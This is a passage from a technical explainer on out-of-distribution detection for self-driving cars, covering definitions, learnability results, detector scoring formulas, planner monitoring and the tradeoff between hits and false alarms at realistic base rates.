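The "long tail" of driving is the huge number of situations that are each very uncommon. Many papers treat the long tail and OOD as the same thing. *LaViPlan* (2025), which trains a vision-language model to plan a car's path, defines OOD scenarios as "rare or novel situations" outside the training domain. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) equates the long tail with unforeseeable OOD scenarios. Li, Lu and colleagues distinguish the two. In their bell-curve example, a very rare value was almost certainly familiar.

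A kind of event can be missing from the training data even though it belongs to the distribution that produced the data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 kinds of odd event, each of which happens on average once per million kilometres, and a developer records a million kilometres of driving. The chance that the recordings contain no example of a given kind is exp(−1), or 37%, so about 370 kinds will be missing. A car driving the same roads will meet one of the missing kinds about every 2,700 kilometres.

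More recording helps here. Ten million kilometres would probably capture all 1,000 kinds, though other kinds of event happen once in ten million kilometres, and there may well be more of those. But if a new type of delivery robot appears on the pavements after recording has ended, the old footage won't contain it, and the developer has to record again.

The distinction therefore matters much more to whoever repairs the model than to the car at the first encounter, when both events look like something with no close match in the training data. A detector that flags only true shifts would fail to flag the missing 370 kinds, and one that flags everything rare will also flag inputs the model handles well.

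### One scene is too little to show a shift

A distribution describes a collection of data, so Sinha and colleagues use the term "shift" only when discussing statistics such as a model's average error. The term is a poor fit for a single scene, such as one with fog.

Suppose 5% of the training trips took place in fog. A single foggy trip doesn't show that the distribution has shifted, because the training data includes foggy trips too. If a fleet makes 1,000 trips in a month and 120 are foggy, rather than the expected 50 or so, the distribution has almost certainly changed. But nobody could tell which foggy trips are out of distribution, because about 50 would have happened anyway and they look like the others.

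A single car can't settle whether an input near the edge is out of distribution by pooling its own frames. A hundred foggy frames in ten seconds would be overwhelming evidence of a shift from the training data if they were independent, but they all come from the same bank of fog. Comparing whole months of fleet data is a sound way to decide when to retrain, but it takes far too long to help a car decide whether to brake.

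### What a detector can learn from familiar data alone

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether these difficulties are limited to particular tests or would affect any algorithm. In their setting, the algorithm trains only on familiar examples and is then tested on a mixture of familiar and OOD inputs. They call OOD detection learnable if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's error approaches that of the best detector available to it, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

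Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection has no guarantees of this kind that hold for every distribution, although ordinary classification does. The problem arises when ordinary driving and some unfamiliar source can both produce the same input, such as a hazy frame. If unfamiliar inputs are common on the road, the best policy may be to flag the frame, and if they are very rare, the best policy is to let it through. The training data contain only ordinary driving, so no amount of them can show which policy is right.

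Overlap between sources is hard to rule out for camera images. Le Lan and Dinh note that with even the slightest Gaussian noise, a standard model of random sensor error, any source could produce any image, though perhaps with a minute probability.

Fang and colleagues show that detection can remain unlearnable even when no input could come from both sources, if the set of possible inputs is infinite and the detector comes from a family of limited complexity, as typical neural networks do. They had conjectured in earlier work that certain well-behaved cases would be learnable, but Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disproved this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* and extended the impossibility to detectors of any complexity. Any finite training set fits infinitely many boundaries, and a detector cautious enough to be safe under all of them has to reject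 a great deal of ordinary input. If half of all inputs are OOD, no method can guarantee an expected error below 25% across all such cases.

Certain assumptions make detection learnable again:

- **A finite set of possible inputs.** With no overlap and a large enough network, this suffices. A digital camera does produce a finite number of images, but the number is so large that the guarantee has little practical value.
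- **A detector that suits every case.** If there are only finitely many possible training distributions, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, one detector can be nearly the best at accepting its familiar inputs and also at rejecting every OOD source that might accompany it.
- **A known gap.** Suppose every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region. If that region has a known maximum size, engineers can also work out in advance how many examples they need.
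- **Smooth densities.** Garov and Chaudhuri show that a gap is unnecessary if the sources don't overlap and one of the two densities changes no faster than a known rate. An OOD density that has to fall gradually to zero can't put much probability right beside the familiar data.

A mattress on an empty motorway may satisfy the gap assumption, provided the developers measure distance using features that change when a mattress is present. Dusk doesn't satisfy it, because each frame is always close to the one taken a minute later. Fang and colleagues call this second kind of problem "near-OOD" and leave its theory as an open question.

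These theorems cover the worst case, so they don't prove that a particular detector will fail on a particular road. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do reasonably well because real data and standard tests happen to have helpful properties. That is plausible, but relying on a good test score then means making an assumption about inputs that nobody has seen. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

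### Models that have already seen the web

Drawing the boundary requires knowing what the training data are, and for the newest driving models, engineers often know only part of them. NVIDIA built *Alpamayo-R1* on Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model with extra training on physical scenes, including driving. A frame can resemble the data from one stage of training but not the data from another.

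*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) shows that whether an input counts as out-of-distribution depends on the model. It compares six driving models on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and NAVSIM. The nuScenes frames are out-of-distribution for three planners trained on NAVSIM data and for SimLingo, which was trained in a simulator, but in-distribution for AutoVLA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5. The NAVSIM scenes are out-of-distribution only for SimLingo.

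Knowing which datasets a model trained on doesn't always settle whether a scene is out of distribution. Alpamayo-1.5 trained on public datasets derived from nuScenes, such as nuScenesQA, which pairs scenes with questions and answers. A model can learn to answer questions about a junction without fully learning to drive through it. Alpamayo-1.5 also trained on NVIDIA's internal fleet recordings, which outsiders can't search for similar scenes.

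Some older out-of-distribution tests are no longer out of distribution for models trained on web data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) looked at ImageNet-C, a standard robustness test that adds noise, blur, weather effects and compression to photographs. They easily found similar pictures in LAION-400M, a collection of web images used for training. A model may therefore do well on artificial fog because it saw fog in training. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) supports that suspicion. It describes training CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on web images filtered to exclude the styles it would be tested on. A significant part of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise came from having seen examples in those styles.

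Li, Klein and colleagues then built six distortions too artificial to be common online, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles that are themselves other pictures. To check that these were more OOD than the old ones, they searched for similar web images, measured the drop in models' accuracy, and calculated a statistical distance between collections of image features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for the new images and 40 for the old. But a drop in accuracy measures how difficult images are, not where they came from, and the distance applies to whole collections, so it can't be used to classify a single frame. The best models also matched or beat the best human observers on the new images, even though these were further from the training data.

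*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) counts an object as OOD if a vision-language model probably learned little about it in training, either because the object is incidental to the scene or because it has an unusual form. The paper doesn't try to list what a model has seen, because most developers don't publish their training data and there is no fixed list of classes to use instead. To find OOD objects, Lin, Bai and colleagues used separate models that score how well an image matches a word. Objects that several of these models flagged became the hard cases, those that only some flagged became the easier ones, and people checked the results. Ten vision-language models did notably worse on these objects, even though the categories were common.

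A half-hidden cyclist at the edge of a frame could be OOD in this sense, which seems useful for a car. The drawback is that OOD now means roughly "what similar models find hard to recognise". That is closer to predicting error, and so to model scope, than to describing where the data came from.

Models get better at telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones as their training sets grow, but only slowly. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a large model pretrained on internet-scale data on photographs from ImageNet classes and from other classes. They gave a simple classifier the model's features and labelled examples of both groups, which a real detector would not have. When comparing one image from each group, the classifier still ranked more than 5% of pairs in the wrong order. For these images, the features did not fully separate the two groups.

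### Boundaries that stay sharp

The boundary is clearest when an input belongs to a class missing from the model's list. Guérin and colleagues accept that this case is better defined than the others, and give the example of a dinosaur, which is OOD for CIFAR10. People still make mistakes in applying it. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) discusses popular OOD test sets that contained images of classes the models had been trained on, so a detector could be penalized for correctly accepting them. Researchers had to check samples from 11 such datasets by hand to produce a clean set of 2,715 images.

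Developers can also draw the line by listing which scenes count as out-of-distribution (OOD). *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) uses a public driving dataset with 1,434 ordinary scenes and 273 scenes labelled OOD. Everyone who uses the dataset gets the same split, but a car on the road has no such list for the scenes it encounters.

*Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution (OOD) scenes by known facts about each scene. The model trained on city streets, junctions and roundabouts. Its OOD tests use types of scenario that never occurred in training, in parts of the map that don't overlap with the training area, at up to 90 km/h. The model's input is a top-down picture in which pixel values encode speed, so these speeds produce values it has never received. The picture also covers only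 96 metres ahead, a distance that two approaching cars, each travelling at 90 km/h, close in less than two seconds.

It is easy to draw a boundary for speed because speed is a single number. In one dimension, the convex hull is the range from the lowest training value to the highest, and Garov and Chaudhuri note that this simple rule learns the boundary, provided the familiar values form one unbroken range and OOD values lie outside it. A car can check its speed and map position at every moment, but neither check shows whether the model will perform well. The first street outside the mapped area may look just like the last one inside it, and a pedestrian in an inflatable dinosaur costume could step onto either street.

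## What do OOD detectors measure?

A car can compare its current speed with the range of speeds in its training data. A camera frame has no such scale, so an OOD detector has to construct one, usually from numbers the driving network already computes. Different families of detectors use different numbers, so the mattress may get a high score from one and a low score from another. Some papers give less familiar inputs higher scores, and others give them lower scores. Below, a higher score always means a less familiar input.

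Most road detectors score each pixel separately, because the car needs to know where the strange object is. Researchers took many of the scoring formulas from work on whole images and applied them pixel by pixel, according to the survey *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025).

### Confidence scores

The simplest detectors use the logits, the raw scores z_1 to z_K that a network computes for its K classes just before softmax. The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability, which treats low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input:

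s(x) = 1 − max_k p(k)

This takes almost no time and requires neither the training data nor access to the network's internals, so a carmaker can add it to a supplier's perception module.

Softmax discards information, though. The logits (10, 2, 1) and (2, −6, −7) give the same confidence, about 0.9995, because the gaps between them are the same. Yet the top class scored 10 in one case and only 2 in the other, and a low top score may mean that the object matched none of the classes well. The maximum logit keeps this information:

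s(x) = −max_k z_k

So does the energy score, which combines all the logits:

s(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

T, the temperature, is a constant that engineers choose, often 1.

| Invented logits | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | 10 | −10.0 |
| (2, −6, −7) | 0.9995 | 2 | −2.0 |
| (8, 8, 8, 0) | 0.33 | 8 | −9.1 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.95 | 4 | −4.1 |

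Softmax confidence can also be low because an object resembles several known classes. Suppose a delivery van gets the logits in the third row, with 8 each for "car", "van" and "truck" and 0 for "road". The three vehicle classes split the probability, so the confidence is only about a third. An unfamiliar object with the logits in the fourth row gets 95%. Softmax confidence therefore ranks the van as more unusual than the unfamiliar object, while the maximum logit and the energy score rank them correctly. Shoeb and colleagues found that the maximum logit did much better than softmax confidence on real road obstacles.

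Researchers have refined these scores in several ways. Because logits tend to run higher for some classes than for others, one version subtracts each class's usual value μ_k and divides by its usual spread σ_k:

s(x) = −max_k (z_k − μ_k) / σ_k

ODIN, another refinement, softens the probabilities with temperature scaling and shifts every pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. The shift tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them.

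None of these scores helps when an unfamiliar object strongly resembles a known class. If a flat grey mattress gets a logit of 10 for "road surface", all of them will be low. A method called ReAct reduces such overconfidence by capping unusually large values inside the network before it computes the logits. But the cap also changes the values for ordinary inputs, and Zhao and colleagues warn that this can make the network less accurate on them.

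### Ensembles and the two kinds of uncertainty

A network's confidence can be low for two reasons. Heavy rain may blur a distant shape so badly that nobody could tell whether it is a cyclist or a motorcyclist. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, and more training data will not remove it. Or the training data may have contained too few motorcyclists for the network to learn the difference. This is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, the kind that should rise on OOD inputs.

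An ensemble is one way to separate the two. Developers train several networks on the same task, with different random starting values or different samples of the data, and run all of them on each frame. They then use entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ_k p(k) log₂ p(k)

For an ensemble, the entropy of the average prediction has two parts:

H(average of p) = average of H(p) + I

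The average of H(p) is the noise. I, the mutual information between the answer and the choice of network, measures how much the networks disagree, and a detector can use it as the OOD score.

Suppose two networks have to choose between "cyclist" and "motorcyclist". If both give each class 50%, the total entropy is 1 bit, all of it from noise. If one gives "cyclist" 100% and the other gives "motorcyclist" 100%, their average is still 50–50 and the total entropy is still 1 bit, but all of it comes from disagreement between the networks. Because total entropy can't distinguish these cases, Shoeb and colleagues consider it reliable only when no familiar input is ambiguous. They add that noise and disagreement are often hard to separate in practice because they are strongly correlated.

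Running several networks takes a lot of computation, and they may all make the same mistake. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tested an ensemble of world models, which are networks that predict what happens after an action. The models shared one frozen image encoder, one source of data and one design. Their predictions differed when the lighting changed, but not when the same action began to have different consequences. Black ice on a normal-looking road would change the consequences of a car's actions in this way.

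Li, Lu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which network is right, shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited familiar data it would vanish, even though the world would still contain unfamiliar objects. When they added training data to a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, its OOD detection got worse and approached that of a single network. Their experiment modelled uncertainty only in the last layer, which was linear. The objection is probably weaker for a full ensemble, because large networks can make the same predictions on all the familiar data and still differ elsewhere.

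### Distances between features

Features are the numbers that a network computes in its last layer before the logits. The Mahalanobis method calculates the average feature vector μ_k for each class and a matrix Σ that describes how the features usually vary. If e(x) is the feature vector of a new input, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

s(x) = min_k (e(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_k)

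The Σ⁻¹ term corrects for normal variation. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a gap of 10 adds 1 to the score in the first feature and 100 in the second.

The method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud, which is often untrue. Müller and Hein, in *Mahalanobis++*, attribute its uneven results to large differences in the length of feature vectors, and show that scaling every vector to the same length mostly solves the problem. The nearest-neighbour method doesn't assume any particular shape. It scores an input by the distance to the m-th closest training example:

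s(x) = ‖e(x) − e_(m)‖

In exchange, the car has to store a large set of training features and search it for every frame. Both methods need access to training data, which a supplier may not share, and both fail if the network gives an unfamiliar object the same features as a familiar one.

### Density models

A density model estimates how common each input is in the training data, and the detector flags the rare ones:

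s(x) = −log p(x)

For road scenes, researchers have usually fitted the density p to a segmentation network's features, not to raw pixels. As the previous section described, a change of scale can change which inputs count as rare. Density models also do badly in practice. Shoeb and colleagues cite several studies in which a model trained on one collection of images gave a higher likelihood to images from another collection than to images from its own.

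One reason is that a density model also learns distinctions that are irrelevant to OOD detection. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that learns the frequency of every breed will rate any dog as 100 times less familiar than any cat. On a motorway, lorries painted in thousands of different liveries could cause the same problem. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model of ImageNet features fit the data progressively worse, its OOD detection steadily improved.

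Some researchers flag inputs that are atypical instead of improbable. In a 3,072-dimensional bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, the centre is the most probable point, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units from it. A typicality test can therefore flag a point at the centre that a probability test would miss, but only if it measures something that is unusual there, such as distance from the centre. The average of the coordinates is close to zero for nearly all samples, so a test that measures it would treat the centre as typical.

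### Reconstruction

Reconstruction methods produce a second version of the image, x̂, and measure how far it differs from the original:

s(x) = d(x, x̂)

In one design, a segmentation network labels every pixel, and a generator trained on ordinary street scenes produces a new image from the labels alone. If the network labels a mattress as road surface, the new image shows tarmac there, and the detector finds the mattress by comparing the two images. Because this method relies on mislabelling, it can detect objects that the network mislabels with high confidence, which softmax scores miss.

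Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel produces many false alarms, because the generator may paint a red car blue or make the whole scene darker. Later methods compare the values that an image-recognition network computes for the two pictures. If F_i(x) is the set of M_i values in layer i, then

d(x, x̂) = Σ_i ‖F_i(x) − F_i(x̂)‖₁ / M_i

where ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences. Labelling, painting and comparing take time, which Shoeb and colleagues regard as a serious obstacle to use in a moving car. A generator can also be too good at its job. Li and colleagues added noise to pictures of textures and gave them to a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that had trained only on ImageNet. It often restored them accurately, leaving little difference for a detector to find. Zhao and colleagues report that interest in reconstruction has declined.

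### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations of the input, one familiar and one not:

s(x) = log p_out(x) − log p_in(x)

In the earlier example with two bell curves, the score is s(x) = 2x − 2, so 1.5 scores 1 (probably OOD) and −3 scores −8 (almost certainly familiar). Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio is the principled way to detect OOD inputs, not merely a repair for density models.

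The difficulty is p_out, which has to come from stand-ins for the unknown. DenseHybrid, a detector for road scenes, trains on ordinary streets with foreign objects pasted into them. It adds the log of a classifier's estimate that a pixel belongs to a pasted object to a density score:

s(x) = log P(out | x) − log p(x)

Such a detector depends on how well the pasted objects represent whatever will be on the road.

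### The "rejected by all" score

Many recent road detectors use Mask2Former, a segmentation network that divides an image into regions before classifying them. It produces N masks, where m_i(h, w) is between 0 and 1 and gives how strongly the pixel at row h and column w belongs to mask i. For each mask it also gives class probabilities p_i(k), with an extra option for "no object". The support for class k at a pixel is

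q_k(h, w) = Σ_i p_i(k) · m_i(h, w)

The "rejected by all" score (RbA) adds up the support for all K known classes and reverses the sign:

s(h, w) = −Σ_k tanh(q_k(h, w))

The tanh function stops any single class from contributing more than 1. Suppose a pixel on ordinary road has a support of 0.97 for "road" and almost none for the other classes. Its score is about −0.75. If a pixel on the mattress has a support of only 0.10 for "road" and none for the other classes, its score is about −0.10. The higher score means that the mattress pixel is less familiar. Softmax would force the mattress pixel's class probabilities to add up to 1, whereas here the support for every class can be low.

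The method still fails if a mask labelled "road" confidently covers the mattress. Zhao and colleagues point out that "no object" doesn't necessarily mean "unknown object", so the score can reflect uncertainty rather than novelty. The method also depends on Mask2Former's design. The version Shoeb and colleagues reviewed uses a backbone with roughly 200 million parameters, which they consider impractical for real-time use in a car.

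### Training on stand-in objects

Developers can also show the network some unfamiliar objects in advance. This is called outlier exposure. For road scenes, they typically cut objects out of a general image collection, such as COCO, and paste them into street images. The network then trains on two goals at once:

loss = error on ordinary data + α × error on outliers

For each outlier, the training target is an equal probability for every class, so the network learns to make low-confidence predictions on outliers. The constant α sets how much weight the outliers get in training. Other versions train the network to give the pasted objects low logits or to put them in a separate class. Some methods create artificial outliers from unlikely combinations of features, so no objects need to be collected.

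Outlier exposure usually improves detection a lot, but it can make the network worse at its main task. In tests by Shoeb and colleagues, segmentation accuracy (the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes) fell by 1.6 percentage points with one method and 2.5 with another. This drop matters because ordinary objects are far more common than unknown ones. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier with and without outliers and tested both versions on familiar classes with changed appearance, such as noisy or blurred pictures. The version trained on outliers was more than 10% less accurate.

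One remedy is to leave the main network unchanged and train a separate module to find unknown objects. This preserves the main network's accuracy on its usual task, but the module's output can conflict with the network's. Zhao and colleagues describe cases in which the module marks an unknown object where the segmentation map shows no object, and the planner then has to choose between the two outputs.

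Shoeb and colleagues ask whether objects are still OOD once a model has trained on them. Suitcases, for example, can still be OOD under the unknown-class definition, because "suitcase" is not on the list of driving classes, but they are not OOD under the distribution definition, because they are now in the training data. A detector trained on images with pasted suitcases may flag a suitcase on the road only because it has learned to recognise suitcases. For a car, it is more useful to know whether the detector also flags kinds of objects it did not train on.

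An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the benefit can be narrow. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unknown" class whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### Do these scores measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that better formulas won't fix OOD detectors, because the detectors don't measure whether an input came from a different source than the training data. A confidence score measures how unsure the model is about which label fits, and a feature distance measures how far the input's features are from those in the training data. A classifier also learns only what helps it separate its own classes, so it may ignore whatever makes an unfamiliar object different.

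Li and colleagues' clearest example is a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of new pictures from these classes correctly. When it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with the cats', so whatever the network used to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks evidently applies to dogs too. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

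Confidence scores can also be low for familiar images. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct, and models are often unsure about them even though they come from the same source as the training data. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to separate these photographs from OOD images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. They tested four confidence scores across 14 models and three OOD datasets. With thresholds set so that 5% of familiar images raised a false alarm, the scores missed more than 60% of the OOD images on average.

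Li and colleagues also tested how much of the error a better feature-based detector could avoid. They used the test described in the previous section, a simple classifier they call the Oracle, which is trained on features from both familiar and OOD images. With four networks trained on ImageNet, the Oracle still made mistakes on difficult datasets, and they consider these mistakes unavoidable. That claim is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might make fewer mistakes with the same features.

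A second test showed that the features contained useful information, but that it was hard to find. Li and colleagues used the OOD images to pick out the directions in feature space that best separated them from in-distribution images, then recalculated the Mahalanobis distance using only those directions. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best 32 directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on the others, so a developer who doesn't know what the unknown objects will look like can't tell which directions to keep.

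Besides ensembles, density models, outlier exposure and an extra class, Li and colleagues tested scores that combine confidence with feature distance. These helped some models on pictures of textures but gave no consistent advantage elsewhere. Larger models with broader training brought only the slow gains already described. Li and colleagues recommend that developers:

- decide first whether the model should cope with a change or flag it, since coping is often better for mild changes in appearance;
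- use an extra "unknown" class only if the unknown objects have something in common and the examples represent them well;
- train on a wide range of data, but be careful with ensembles when there is already plenty of familiar data;
- work towards methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

They give autonomous driving as an example of where an "unknown" class may be unrealistic, because the unknown objects are different each time.

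### Replies to the critique

Some poor results come from faulty tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, examined a detector for scanned documents that had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than chance. The test counted memos as OOD, although the model had trained on memos. When Balachandran removed them from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. But this doesn't refute Li and colleagues. In 19 settings without the fault, a classifier given labelled OOD examples reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

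Results on road obstacles are more encouraging. Shoeb and colleagues describe UEM, which takes features from DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images, and uses stand-in outliers to calculate a likelihood ratio. On one benchmark, it caught 95% of obstacle pixels while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. UEM's developers found that DINOv2's features worked better than those of networks trained on labelled images or on pairs of images and text. Another detector, PixOOD, also uses DINOv2 and ranks among the best on a second benchmark, even though it trains on no outliers.

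These results are compatible with most of the critique. A likelihood ratio is close to what Li and colleagues say detectors should calculate, and they agree that broad training helps. The main disagreement is whether unknown road objects have enough in common for stand-ins to represent them. They probably do on these benchmarks, because only pixels within the road area count, so the task is close to separating "road" from "anything on the road". A pasted sofa is a reasonable stand-in for a mattress there, but it would be a much worse one for a person in a dinosaur costume on the pavement, or for a familiar set of cones in an unfamiliar arrangement.

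### Detectors based on language

A vision-language model can compare an image with words. CLIP, for example, turns pictures and phrases into vectors that are close together when they match. If v(x) is the vector for an object in the image and t_k is the vector for the name of class k, a simple OOD score is

s(x) = −max_k cos(v(x), t_k)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Developers can add a class by typing its name, without retraining the model, though they still have to decide which names count as familiar. *ALOOD* (2026) applies CLIP's language vectors to lidar and needs only the part of CLIP that processes text. Lidar is a harder case than camera images. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, note that its data are sparse and incomplete, which blurs the line between familiar and unfamiliar shapes.

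Other systems prompt a model with text. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) used vision-language models, with no extra training, to recognise the conditions that define a car's design domain. Prompts that included definitions and had the model reason step by step in several assigned roles worked best, while some other prompts caused it to overlook more conditions.

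Large models are slow, so designers often use them only after a quicker check. Hodge and colleagues describe AESOP, which compares the current situation with past experience and then uses a large language model to choose a fallback. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for driving, though it proposes a different system. When an anomaly monitor raises an alarm, a vision-language model decides whether the car should continue or stop, and until then the car follows a stretch of path that suits both choices.

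### Monitoring the planner

A perception detector can flag a mattress on the roadside that doesn't affect the drive. Monitoring the planner may avoid this, because its output reflects what matters for the car's path. But few researchers seem to have tried OOD detection on the newest driving models. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that methods for detecting OOD inputs during driving exist, but current evaluations of vision-language-action models don't include them.

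Some monitors score confidence in paths instead of labels. Another of the alternative systems in *AutoAgent0* takes the planner's 32 best candidate paths and gives equal weight to the entropy of their scores and the gap between the top two scores. When uncertainty is high, the car brakes gently, and it stops if the warning persists. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) generates many possible paths and measures uncertainty by their spread. A simple rule based on this spread improved the driving score in simulation by 1.7%. Like softmax, both approaches can confuse ambiguity with unfamiliarity. If a car could pass a parked van on either side, its candidate paths will spread out even though the scene is routine.

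Other monitors examine the numbers inside the planner. *SRP* (2026) uses a driving model's internal representations of road users, the car and the map to predict whether a serious failure will happen soon, whether or not the scene is unusual. Such access may not be necessary. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicted large planning errors using only the car's own motion, its navigation command and the planned path, with an AUROC of 0.924. Adding the planner's internal features brought no statistically clear improvement. The planned path was also part of the study's definition of an error, which could have inflated the result. The researchers therefore repeated the test with other outcomes, such as touching the edge of the road, and the internal features still added nothing measurable.

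A learned monitor can also receive inputs unlike its own training data. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained one on a planner's internal features and found that it did worse on driving sequences that were not in its training data. Features from different sequences formed separate clusters, and some of the monitor's false alarms fell in a gap between training examples.

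For models that explain their decisions in words, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether the planned path matches the explanation. This could catch a plan to accelerate when the explanation is that the car will stop. If the model mistakes the mattress for road, the check would not catch the error, because an explanation that the lane is clear matches a plan to drive straight on.

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that draws the car's planned path on the camera image and has a vision-language model judge whether the path is safe. The monitor detects hazards rather than OOD inputs, but the results show how much an alarm's performance can depend on how engineers derive it from a large model's output. In simulation, one model flagged 4.6% of the paths that led to a collision,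 and another flagged 39.1%. The researchers then trained a small classifier on each model's internal features and adjusted the alarm threshold using recorded outcomes. The detection rates rose to 89.6% and 88.4%, but the monitors now also raised alarms on 51.8% and 44.5% of the safe paths.

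## How do hits and false alarms trade off, and how can a threshold be set without examples of the unknown?

The monitors that Marques and colleagues adjusted caught more of the dangerous paths but also raised more false alarms. Engineers face a similar tradeoff when they pick a threshold for any detector whose scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

### One detector at every threshold

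Suppose a detector's scores follow the same two bell curves as the toy example of Li and colleagues, with a mean of 0 for ordinary frames, a mean of 2 for OOD frames and a standard deviation of 1 for both. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, a threshold t gives

TPR = 1 − Φ(t − 2) and FPR = 1 − Φ(t)

| Threshold | OOD frames caught (TPR) | Ordinary frames flagged (FPR) |
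|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 95% | 36% |
| 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 1.64 | 64% | 5% |
| 2.33 | 37% | 1% |
| 3.09 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 4.26 | 1.2% | 0.001% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. A detector that guesses at random gives a diagonal line. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a random OOD frame scores higher than a random ordinary one. Here the difference between the two scores has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92.

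No row of the table looks usable in a car, even though the AUROC is 0.92. A threshold that catches 95% of OOD frames also flags more than a third of ordinary driving frames, and one that holds the false alarm rate to 0.1% misses 86% of OOD frames. Catching 95% of OOD frames at a 0.1% false alarm rate would require the two means to be about 4.7 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.9996.

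### Rare events and ten decisions a second

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so an FPR of 0.1% means 36 false alarms an hour. How many alarms are real depends on the base rate π, the share of all frames that are OOD:

share of alarms that are real = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose one frame in 100,000 is OOD. At the threshold with an FPR of 0.1%, the detector raises about 100 false alarms per 100,000 frames and, on average, 0.14 true ones, so about one alarm in 725 is real. A detector that caught every OOD frame at the same FPR would raise that only to one in 101, because ordinary frames far outnumber OOD ones. Raising the threshold to the value in the last row of the table cuts false alarms to about one every three hours, but the detector then catches only 1.2% of OOD frames, and about one alarm in 86 is real.

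The base rate also matters in theory. Garov and Chaudhuri show that knowing it in advance can affect whether an algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs, but only when no detector could separate familiar and unfamiliar inputs perfectly. The scores in the example overlap, as do those of every real detector discussed so far.

### Neighbouring frames are not separate trials

Two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture, so false alarms tend to come in clusters. The average is still 36 falsely flagged frames an hour, but if low sun keeps the score above the threshold for two seconds at a time, each episode contains 20 of them, and passengers notice fewer than two interruptions an hour.

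OOD frames come in groups too. A mattress that stays in view for five seconds appears in 50 frames. If one frame in 100,000 is OOD, the car meets one such object every five million frames, or about 139 hours of driving, and has about 250 false interruptions in that time. This ratio is more useful than the one alarm in 725, though it still looks bad for the detector.

Correlation also affects the chance of detecting the mattress at all. With a TPR of 14% per frame and 50 independent frames, the detector would almost certainly flag at least one. If all 50 frames got the same score, the chance would still be 14%. The real chance is probably in between, since the mattress grows larger in the image as the car approaches. But if the first alarm came on the fiftieth frame, it would be too late to help a car travelling at 110 km/h.

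### What the usual metrics hide

A second invented detector shows how much information an AUROC can leave out. Its scores for ordinary frames are the same as the first detector's, but its OOD scores have a mean of 3.16 and a standard deviation of 2, so some OOD frames get very high scores and others get scores typical of ordinary frames.

| Measure | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
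| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| OOD frames caught when 0.1% of ordinary frames are flagged | 14% | 51% |
| Ordinary frames flagged when 95% of OOD frames are caught | 36% | 55% |
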